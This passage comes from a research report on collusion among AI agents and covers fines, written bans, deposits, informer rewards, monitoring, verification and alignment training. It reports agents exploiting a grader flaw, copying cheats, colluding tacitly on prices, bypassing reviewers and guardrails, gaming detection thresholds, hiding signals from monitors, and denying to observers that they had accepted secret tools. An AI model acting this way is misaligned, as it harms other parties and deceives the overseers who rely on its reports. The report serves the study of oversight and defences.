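Both processes seem to have contributed. Agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and left them in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

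## Instructions against collusion and rules with penalties

An operator can forbid collusion without knowing why its agents collude. A written ban is easy to add to any system, but agents may ignore it. The DeepMind swarm had clear instructions against cheating, but 14 of its agents exploited the grader's flaw anyway. An enforced rule adds a consequence outside the agents' prompts for violations that someone detects.

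### One market under three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the two approaches in Lin and colleagues' two-firm market, where one firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each firm can make up to 100 units in total per round, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. The firms cannot send each other messages, but each sees up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and keeps notes. Each aims to maximise long-run profit.

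The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against both of the others, which makes six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime.

The first regime had no rule. In the second, every prompt contained a written ban on coordinating quantities, on specialising in some products while leaving others to a competitor, and on holding back output to raise prices. It included a warning that the firms' decisions "may be monitored", but nothing happened to a firm that broke the ban. In the third regime, a separate program detected market division and imposed penalties.

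### From market data to a fine

The enforced regime starts from a public rulebook, a file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status and the sanction that goes with it.

Suppose that Firm 1 makes 80 units of A and 5 of B, while Firm 2 does the reverse. Firms in the original study often settled near these quantities. After the round, a program called the Oracle examines the public figures. It uses fixed thresholds, not a language model, to look for four warning signs:

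- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs stay unusually close for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

The last two apply here, since Firm 1 sells 94% of all A. If the pattern crosses the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case with the figures as evidence.

Under the rulebook, the case and the firm's current status then determine a permitted sanction, such as a move from "active" to "warning". A second program, the Controller, checks that the rulebook allows the move and that no waiting period blocks it. It then applies the sanction and records the case, the evidence and the change of status in a permanent log. Both firms see the new status in their next prompts.

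A firm that continues to divide the market after a warning must pay a fine. The fine starts at 35% of the round's profit and can rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the Controller can suspend the firm, which forces its production to zero for several rounds. A firm that improves for two consecutive rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level.

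### What happened to market division

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the products and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with their values under competition, where each firm already devotes about 64% of its output to its cheaper product.

They then sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The table's second column converts the tier thresholds into the share of output that each firm devotes to its main product, assuming the two firms mirror each other.

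| Tier | Share in main product | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | 64–67% | 11% of runs | 11% | 48% |
| 2, moderate | 67–74% | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| 3, strong | 74–84% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 4, severe | Over 84% | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The mean tier was 3.10 without a rule, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with the enforced rule. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under enforcement. No run reached tier 0 in any regime, so enforcement reduced market division without eliminating it.

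The written ban reduced the number of severe runs only from 45 to 40. That difference could easily be chance, although 90 runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The ban's effect also varied between models. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two Grok-4 Fast agents played each other, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when two GPT-5 Mini agents did. The enforced rule lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of identical ones.

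### How much the fines contributed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect a penalty to deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability of a sanction and S is what the sanction costs the firm. In this market, two firms that each make only their cheaper product, and charge the monopoly price for it, earn $1,800 a round. Under competition each would earn about $1,444, so Δπ is $356. If a fine lasts for one round, the lowest rate costs a colluding firm $630, and collusion stops paying once the chance of a fine reaches 57%. At the 75% rate a chance of 27% is enough, and at the highest rate 20%.

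Market division is easy to see in public figures, so a firm that did this calculation would comply from the start, but most did not. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Firms seem to have learned more from being penalised, or from reading about penalties, than from the rulebook itself.

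The penalties also came with notices that advised a firm under review to "diversify across commodities" and listed how many more clean rounds it needed. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but its text never changed and gave the firm no feedback on its behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the notices without the fines, so their results cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines. The advice may matter a great deal, since Cahyono found that a penalty reduced collusion in one model far more when a message explained the penalty.

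A fine reaches a language model with fixed weights only as text, a lower number in the next prompt, so it works only if the model responds to that number. Suspension stops the firm from producing, however the model responds. Penalties can act more directly on agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents set prices and lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

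The comparison with the written ban was also somewhat uneven. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits after trying several versions, but they do not describe a similar search for the best wording of the ban. The Oracle also checked for much the same patterns that determined the tier, so a firm could lower its tier by learning what triggered a fine, without becoming more competitive. The researchers acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

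A market can fall in a high tier, and so count as severe collusion, even when its prices are below the competitive level. For example, if each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, customers can buy 85 units of each product, compared with about 73 under competition. The price is then $57.50 instead of about $63.

Profits also suggest that the firms were far from perfect collusion. Without a rule, the two firms together earned $79,829 per run. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the firms averaged at most $3,193 a round, compared with $2,889 under competition and $3,600 under perfect collusion. The total fell to $66,815 under the enforced rule, but part of the drop came from the fines. The experiment is strong evidence that enforcement can change how firms divide a market, but much weaker evidence that it lowers prices.

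### Agents that obeyed a ban

Keppo and colleagues got a very different result with a simpler instruction. They told GPT-5-mini agents in a price-setting market to avoid collusion, without saying how. The table shows the average price in five runs of each condition. The competitive price was about $1.47, and each unit cost the sellers $1.

| Agents | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
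| Two patient | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| One patient, one myopic | $2.00 | $1.05 |
| Unequal data | $2.09 | $1.44 |
| Two myopic | $1.05 | $1.03 |

The instruction ended the collusion but also pushed prices below the competitive level. At $1.04, each seller earns only about a tenth of what it would earn at the competitive price. The agents seem to have taken avoiding collusion to mean charging as little as possible, which is not how independent sellers maximise profit. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that regulators would struggle to verify it.

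Instructions against collusion worked less well on other models in the same kind of market. A written warning that Garra added to the prompts of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered their prices but did not eliminate pricing above the competitive level. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents running DeepSeek-R1 continued to collude tacitly despite instructions in their prompts not to.

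Whether the ban worked on DeepSeek-R1 depends on whether one looks at price or profit. With the ban, the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900, but a profit-based measure of the sellers' gain from collusion fell by more than half, from 0.442 to 0.188. Prices can rise while profits fall because a seller that charges too much loses customers.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model cannot fully explain why a ban worked for Keppo and colleagues but failed for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, because GPT-5 Mini took part in both experiments. Under the ban, it cut its prices almost to cost in the first experiment but divided the market more than before in the second.

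The type of market probably affects how easily an agent can follow a ban on collusion. An agent that sets prices can take the obvious step of charging less. An agent that chooses quantities has to make more of the product that costs it $50 and less of the one that costs it $40. This looks wasteful to a firm seeking profit, and the agent may think it sensible to specialise in the product that is cheaper for it to make.

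The measures also differ, since Keppo and colleagues looked at prices, while the tiers reflect only how the firms divided their products. If GPT-5 Mini responded to the written ban by making much more of its cheaper product, prices would have fallen and its tier would have risen. The ban would then have reduced collusion as measured by price but not as measured by tier. Total profits fell by about 4% under the ban across all pairings, which is compatible with slightly lower prices but too small a change to show whether this happened.

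Wording is another possible reason, since the longer ban also told each firm to set the quantities "that maximise YOUR firm's profit", which may have weakened the prohibition. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller differences, and Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices with two prompts that never mentioned collusion. But wording and market together may not fully explain the results, because the DeepSeek agents set prices too and were harder to persuade. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test both bans in both markets with the same models, and report prices as well as market shares.

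Until then, an operator can't assume that a ban will work just because it worked elsewhere. A ban may still be worth including, since it takes little effort to add, but the operator needs to test it with the actual model and task.

### Penalties that grow with the harm

The effect of a penalty depends on how it is calculated as well as on its size. Garra draws on a model of human cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, which distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the overcharge. In that model, fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because once the members have decided to collude, they risk the same fine at a high price as at a moderate one.

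Damages give a cartel a reason to limit its price increases. If a cartel that is caught must pay three dollars for every dollar of overcharge, then, ignoring lost sales, raising the price by another dollar is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. In general, to remove the profit from an increase, the damages multiple times the probability of detection must be at least 1.

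Garra tested this by reducing the agents' payoffs by the damages they should expect. Agents given the profit prompt then charged close to the competitive price, and no longer charged significantly more than agents given the undercutting prompt. Adding a third seller that set random prices had an even stronger effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Both measures worked better than the written warning.

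The fines in the two-product market also grow somewhat with the offence, because they are a share of profit. However, they are based on a firm's whole profit, including what it would have earned honestly. Such a fine is simpler to calculate than damages, which require the operator to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

### Deposits and rewards for informers

A penalty is useless if the offender can't pay it or leaves first. An operator can avoid this problem by collecting a deposit in advance and keeping it if the agent colludes. If G is the gain from colluding and p the chance of detection, the deposit D is large enough when

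p × D ≥ G

The deposit has to be at least 1,200 for a gain of 300 and a 25% chance of detection, or at least 3,000 if the chance is only 10%. If the operator can also take back the gain, these minimums fall to 900 and 2,700.

The deposit becomes impractical when detection is very unlikely. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore reward colluders for reporting each other. Their system does not explicitly forbid collusion. Every agent pays an honesty deposit D on joining, and the first colluder to submit a valid report receives the other colluders' deposits, which total (n − 1) × D in a coalition of n agents.

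Suppose there are 100 tasks, each worth a profit of 20. Two colluders that took all of them would earn 1,000 each. If one informed, it would collect the other's deposit, so the deposit has to be at least 1,000 for reporting to pay as well as colluding. Five colluders would earn 400 each, and an informer would collect four deposits, so a deposit of 100 is enough. Large coalitions are therefore easier to break up than small ones.

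Paying for reports creates new ways to cheat, which Liu and colleagues try to block. To discourage false accusations, they require an informer to put down a second deposit, which the informer loses if the accused agents do not then behave as reported. Reports that arrive after the damage has happened earn nothing, so agents cannot profit from the collusion and then collect a reward for reporting it. Colluders might also demand deposits from one another and keep those of anyone who informs. To counter this, informers can sign reports in a way that proves they belong to the system but hides which member they are. This offers little protection in a coalition of two, where the other colluder can guess who informed.

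They tested the deposits with language models in a simulation of ten agents that choose tasks worth 100 each. Colluders could defer to one another to monopolise tasks, or physically block other agents. With no deposit, every agent that could collude did. With the models' randomness set to zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. With more randomness, collusion fell close to zero in all three models tested only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

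Both the reward and the anonymity reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek colluded 63% of the time, and 85% when informers were not anonymous. Without the reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000, more than at some lower deposits, which is hard to explain if its choices depended only on gains and losses.

The deposits that worked were also far smaller than the theory requires in the worst case, where two agents could take all 1,000 tasks in the simulation at no cost to themselves. Each would then earn 50,000, and the deposit would have to match that. Small deposits may have been enough because the possible gains were much smaller in practice, but the models may also have reacted to the presence of a penalty, whatever its size. An agent that reads about forfeited deposits and rewards for informers can easily tell that its operator disapproves of collusion,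 even if no rule forbids it, so the deposits may work partly as an instruction.

Liu and colleagues also report that the system's performance returned to normal after a colluder informed on the others. But they had decided in advance that one colluder would inform, so the simulations test the effect of a report, not how often agents would make one. They describe the approach as an alternative to resource-intensive detection, but somebody still has to check each report against what the accused agents do.

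A small physical test produced more natural collusion. Language models controlled a robot car and two robot arms that competed to pick up blocks. Without deposits, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car tried to make the arms bid against each other. With deposits and rewards, the agents refused to collude, and several looked for chances to report others.

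### Who should pay

Rewarding informers is a standard tool against human cartels. Under leniency programmes, the first member to confess escapes punishment, which makes every member worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues cite a European cartel of truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

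They also describe Banerjee's version for pricing agents. An operator promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the other sellers punish it by cutting theirs. If the promise is credible, every seller has a reason to cut first, prices fall to the competitive level, and the operator never has to pay.

Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work particularly well against tacit collusion, but they also give a reason it might not. Unlike a human conspirator, who knows about the conspiracy and can hand over emails, an agent that drifted into high prices may have no representation of having colluded, and so nothing to confess. Banerjee's scheme avoids this problem because a seller only has to cut its price, but most reporting schemes, including Liu and colleagues' deposits, need an agent that can describe the plan.

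Even when collusion is evident, it can be hard to decide whom to punish. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to particular people. With AI agents, the cause may be the training of a model that several firms use, one firm's prompt, or how the agents reacted to each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that if responsibility is unclear, sanctions may be arbitrary or punish a company for behaviour it never programmed.

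An agent's identity is also easy to change. If a platform bans an agent or lowers its reputation, the owner can slightly change the model and register it as a new agent. It is unclear how different a model has to be to count as new. A deposit is less vulnerable to this trick because the owner loses the money even if they register a new agent, provided the platform detects the collusion before returning the deposit.

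*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes holding firms responsible for the agents they use. Regulators would presume that reasoning agents collude, and a firm would have to show otherwise by testing its agents in simulated markets before they make real decisions. Nobody would need to prove what the agent or its owner intended. The drawback is that the test has to resemble the market where the agent will work. GPT-5 Mini reacted in opposite ways to a ban in two simple markets, which suggests that the result could depend heavily on which market is simulated.

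## Verification, monitoring and guardrails

Fining colluders and rewarding informers works only if somebody can establish that agents colluded. An operator can look for signs of collusion in the agents' work (verification) or in their messages and behaviour (monitoring). It can also use guardrails to block harmful actions before they take effect.

Suppose two agents in a software team agree to approve each other's code without testing it. A verifier runs the tests and rejects code that fails. It needs a standard to test against and access to the code, and it must not be part of the agreement. A monitor reads the agents' messages and reports the deal. It has to see the channel they use and tell the deal from ordinary planning, and somebody has to act on the report. In the DeepMind swarm, nobody read the whistleblowers' complaints until the run was over. A guardrail stops untested code from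 being released, whoever approved it. It needs a rule, written in advance, that separates harmful actions from acceptable ones.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

An operator can use several checkers and reject work if any of them finds a fault. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

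Now suppose that half the time the three share one judgement, perhaps because they run on the same model. In those cases they are no better than a single checker and miss 10% of faults. The rest of the time they miss 0.1%, so overall they miss

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

This is about fifty times as many as before, and adding checkers hardly helps, because even ten of them would miss 5%. Extra checkers also reject more good work. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good work, three independent checkers together reject 27% of it.

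Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of real models overlap. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

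Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above 2.6 votes. In the example above, the three checkers have a correlation of 0.5 and are worth 1.5 votes.

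The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a test with fixed correct answers, where the judges chose the better of two responses.

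Using models from different companies helped little. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors even when their developers differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge, though its results can't show how much of this comes from unclear marking conventions.

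A study of models checking each other's answers gives more reason to mix model families. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

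On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. This was true even when the two came from different families, which may explain why Kohli found so little benefit from mixing companies. Having different developers is only a rough sign that two checkers are independent, so an operator should measure how often they make the same mistakes, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many both miss.

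### Checkers with something to gain

Unlike the models in these studies, a checker in a coalition has a reason to accept bad work. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend separate overseers with no stake in the other agents' reward.

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied what happens when an overseer can profit from the agents it oversees. In each of 4,320 games, five agents played 15 rounds. Each agent received ten points per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. In one version, each player received half a point for every point in the pool, so contributing a point left the group 1.5 points better off overall but the contributor half a point worse off. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could accept them and still impose a fine.

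GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if the players had made them no offer, but only 1.8 if they had. When the leaders had instructions to put the group's earnings first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7. Players chose whether to make an offer, so those who did may have differed in other ways, but the leniency appeared at nearly every level of contribution. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders didn't show this leniency, and players rarely made them offers. But these leaders often fined so heavily that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperating.

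Publishing the contributions, offers and fines did not reliably help. With self-interested Luna leaders, allowing payments cut the group's earnings by 8.4% when the record was secret and by 20.2% when everyone could see it. Publishing the record also significantly reduced earnings when the researchers added a player that never contributed and always offered the leader one point. A public record can show other agents that breaking the rules goes unpunished, as the DeepMind library did.

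### Two remedies tested in Colosseum

Nakamura and colleagues tested monitoring in their software task. Two agents running GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to collude and a private channel for doing so. A monitor running the same model read the channel and, when it found a private deal about jobs, posted it on the public board. The researchers ran 40 versions of the task with and without this audit. With the audit, the pair's coalition advantage over the rest of the team fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.71 to 6.06, but excludes zero.

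The audit detected a deal and also told the victims about it, so its effect may depend on the other agents being able to respond. The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, even a harmless one, so in a real team it would expose many useful arrangements. The agents in the test had also been told to collude, and their messages are probably easier to recognise than those of agents that start colluding unprompted.

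The second test examined verification. In the meeting task, colluders running GPT-4.1-mini spread the false claim that one participant was away all week. Without a way to check, other agents believed the claim in eight of 40 cases. When every agent could see a tamper-proof record of the participant's true availability, they believed it in none of 40. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, so the record seems to have worked by letting the other agents recognise the lie. With only 40 cases, the true rate of belief when the record is available could still be as high as about 7%.

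This setting favours verification because every agent already had a correct record of the exact fact in dispute. Checking with peers is less reliable. When each colluder lied about a different participant, agents in well-connected networks often rejected the lies after comparing reports with their neighbours. Comparing reports helps less when several colluders repeat the same lie, because matching reports from one coalition are weak evidence.

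### Oversight and pressure in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether oversight lowers prices. Five buyers and five sellers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In most conditions, the sellers could message each other every round.

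In sessions with oversight, the sellers' prompts warned them that they would lose their trading licence if found colluding. A separate agent scored their messages from 1 to 4 for collusion. If it gave a 4, all the sellers received another warning and could send no more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session. In other sessions, a message from the company's chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy profit margins.

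| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $86.18–$89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06–$92.87 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $85.15–$87.30 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $95.84–$96.60 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–$96.55 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices, and their written plans showed more coordination. But actual trade prices rose by only $2.81, which could be chance. The sellers also earned less in total, $451 compared with $613, perhaps because they lost trades by holding out for more. This difference is uncertain too.

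Oversight clearly lowered the trade price, by $4.28. The experiment can't show which part of the oversight worked, because it introduced the warnings, the overseer and the message limit at the same time. The price under oversight was close to the price without any messages, so restricting communication might explain most of the effect. Warnings alone seem to achieve less. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or thoughts generally reduced collusion only slightly.

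Pressure from the chief executive had the largest effect, raising the price by $5.74, and adding oversight lowered it by only ten cents. Some of this increase may not be collusion. The message also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades, and a seller can raise that average on its own by making a few expensive trades. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers under pressure may simply have become less willing to lower their prices. An operator in this position would probably achieve more by removing the instruction than by adding a monitor.

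### Whether monitoring moves collusion elsewhere

A common objection to monitoring is that agents will find another way to coordinate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes open agreements as the easiest form of collusion to detect, but warns that training agents to avoid detection would encourage less visible forms. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, which a monitor may miss. Tacit collusion needs no messages at all, as Fish and colleagues showed with their pricing agents.

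Agrawal and colleagues' results support only part of this objection. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after losing their longer messages, but they were less effective. Their asking prices moved further apart, and trade prices stayed low. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, however, an agent implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more when told that its thoughts would be monitored, although its written reasoning looked no more collusive.

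The objection is therefore strongest when a monitor's output is used to train an agent, because the agent can then learn to pass the monitor's checks instead of competing honestly. It is weaker when the operator uses an alarm to find and repair a fault. The agents in Agrawal and colleagues' study had little time to adapt in thirty rounds of trading, so the results may understate the problem for agents with long memories.

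Collusion is harder to hide when an operator monitors outcomes as well as messages. Idowu and colleagues distinguish monitoring communication, including messages and notes in memory, from monitoring behaviour, such as prices and the use of shared resources. A cartel that leaves no trace in its messages still has to raise prices to profit. Classifiers applied to agents' hidden states could provide another signal, though they may partly detect what an agent was told rather than what it decided.

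All of these signals can produce false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman's tests include several honest groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that use a private channel for legitimate coordination and groups that favour the colluders' option because of its cost. False alarms matter more when collusion is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 conversations involve collusion, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Punishing agents on every alarm would mostly punish honest ones, but checking the work behind 109 conversations is much easier than checking all 10,000.

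### Harm through permitted actions

*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail system that can allow or block an action, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, or ask the user for approval. If several checks give different results, the system applies the strictest response. The checks may still all miss the same problem, for the same reasons that several verifiers can.

Guardrails have more trouble stopping coalitions whose members all stay within their permissions. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, agents that bypassed the reviewer edited only files they owned, so a guardrail based on file ownership would have allowed every edit. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found a similar gap in tests with pairs of agents. Enforcing permissions prevented harm from agents exceeding their assigned scope, but an agent could still harm the other by misreporting its own situation,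 which it was allowed to report. To block this, a guardrail needs information from a source other than the reporting agent, and it must not block ordinary competition. The paper leaves open whether enforcement that works for two agents would also stop coalitions in larger groups.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) says that a well-configured external guardrail should control a single agent, but that several agents may still collude. It describes a shared record that restricts all agents to approved tasks as more reliable, arguing that this forces them to comply even if their owners have different priorities. That seems too optimistic for markets, where setting a price is an approved task even if the price is collusive. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents teamed up to get around safety restrictions in simulations by Emergence AI,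 which sells agent systems.

### When the rule can be met and the checker is independent

Verification doesn't require recognising a coalition, because it checks the work instead of the agents. Code that fails a sound test is faulty whether the agents that wrote it colluded, drifted into bad habits or made an honest mistake.

Verification works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Lu and colleagues found that checkers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. To check a finished Sudoku, for example, a model only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Checkers helped less with questions of fact, where they need much the same knowledge as the solver. Verification does little against a price cartel, because no single price is faulty the way a program can be.

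The evidence also has to reach the checker. Once the repaired channel delivered complete logs, Cahyono's former colluders accepted only two of 135 faulty pieces of work, or about 1.5%. If a second checker independently missed one fault in ten, only about one faulty piece in 700 would pass both. Two agents could still agree to approve each other's bad work, but they would gain little, because a second checker outside their agreement would reject nine in ten of the faults they let through.

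## What alignment training does in a group

Alignment training is supposed to make agents less willing to collude, whereas checks and guardrails only limit what colluding agents can achieve. Developers use it to teach a model to be honest, to refuse harmful requests and to accept limits set by people, often through conversations with a single user. In a group, the model may face pressures that are absent from those conversations, because other agents may offer it deals, set a bad example or exploit its restraint.

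### An unfair advantage that agents can decline

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a tool for colluding when they were free to refuse it. The study used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, but cleaning earns nothing. Players can also zap a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

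An agent was offered either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. There was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, still as private and exclusive but without the word "unfair" or any mention of fighting the other players. The table shows acceptance rates for four newer models and five of the original twelve. The other seven accepted every offer under both descriptions.

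| Model | Unfair offer, channel | Unfair offer, hints | Neutral offer, channel | Neutral offer, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
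| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models refused the unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, which suggests training has made some difference. But all four accepted the neutral channel every time.

When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the eight larger models of the original twelve, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Without the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always took the channel. DeepSeek-R1 also accepted less often, and the other models hardly changed. When an offer mentioned that an evaluator could inspect the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints 36% of the time instead of 68%. Both OpenAI models still accepted every neutral offer.

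Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the refusals depend more on cues in the wording than on what the tool does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing when they removed only the word "unfair" or only the statement that the game's designer had chosen the agent, but stopped refusing when they removed all such cues. It also refused fair tools that the designer offered to every player, so its refusal of the unfair ones does not show that it recognised collusion.

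However, in a game about bluffing, an agent could reasonably assume that a private channel described in neutral terms is part of the game. The agents may therefore have switched from refusing the tool to accepting it because they believed it was allowed, not because they didn't care about fairness. An operator still has reason to worry, because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair.

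### What the alliances did

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small, older models play both games to see how agents used the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game, while the outsiders' scores hardly changed.

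In Cleanup, the alliance hurt the two outsiders, whose average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 with the secret channel, but the partners gained nothing. The partners zapped as often as before, so they had probably stopped zapping each other and concentrated on the outsiders.

The results with the secret hints are weaker evidence that agents are disposed to collude. In Liar's Bar, the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so an agent that accepted them could collude just by following instructions.

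One unwilling model could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted the unfair hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. This protection might not last in a longer game, where a rejected agent could ask another agent.

Some of the newer models also lied about having accepted a tool. When an observer could see only their public reports, Claude Sonnet 5 denied every acceptance of a secret tool and GPT-5.5 denied some, while Claude Opus 5 denied none. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so it may have been reacting to the presence of an observer rather than hiding collusion specifically.

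### Societies of ten agents

Researchers at Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems, tested groups over a much longer period in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Ten agents with memories, jobs and more than 120 tools lived in a simulated town for 15 days. They needed energy to survive and could vote on new laws at a town hall. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for hitting each other, stealing and burning down buildings.

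Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. The crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The lies are statements that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the town's records. Most came from agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
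|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The Grok town died out after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to collect enough energy, and all died within a week. The Claude town was peaceful and added 32 articles to its constitution, but 98% of its votes were in favour, so there was little debate. It also had the most confirmed lies, so counting only crimes would have made its agents look better behaved than they were.

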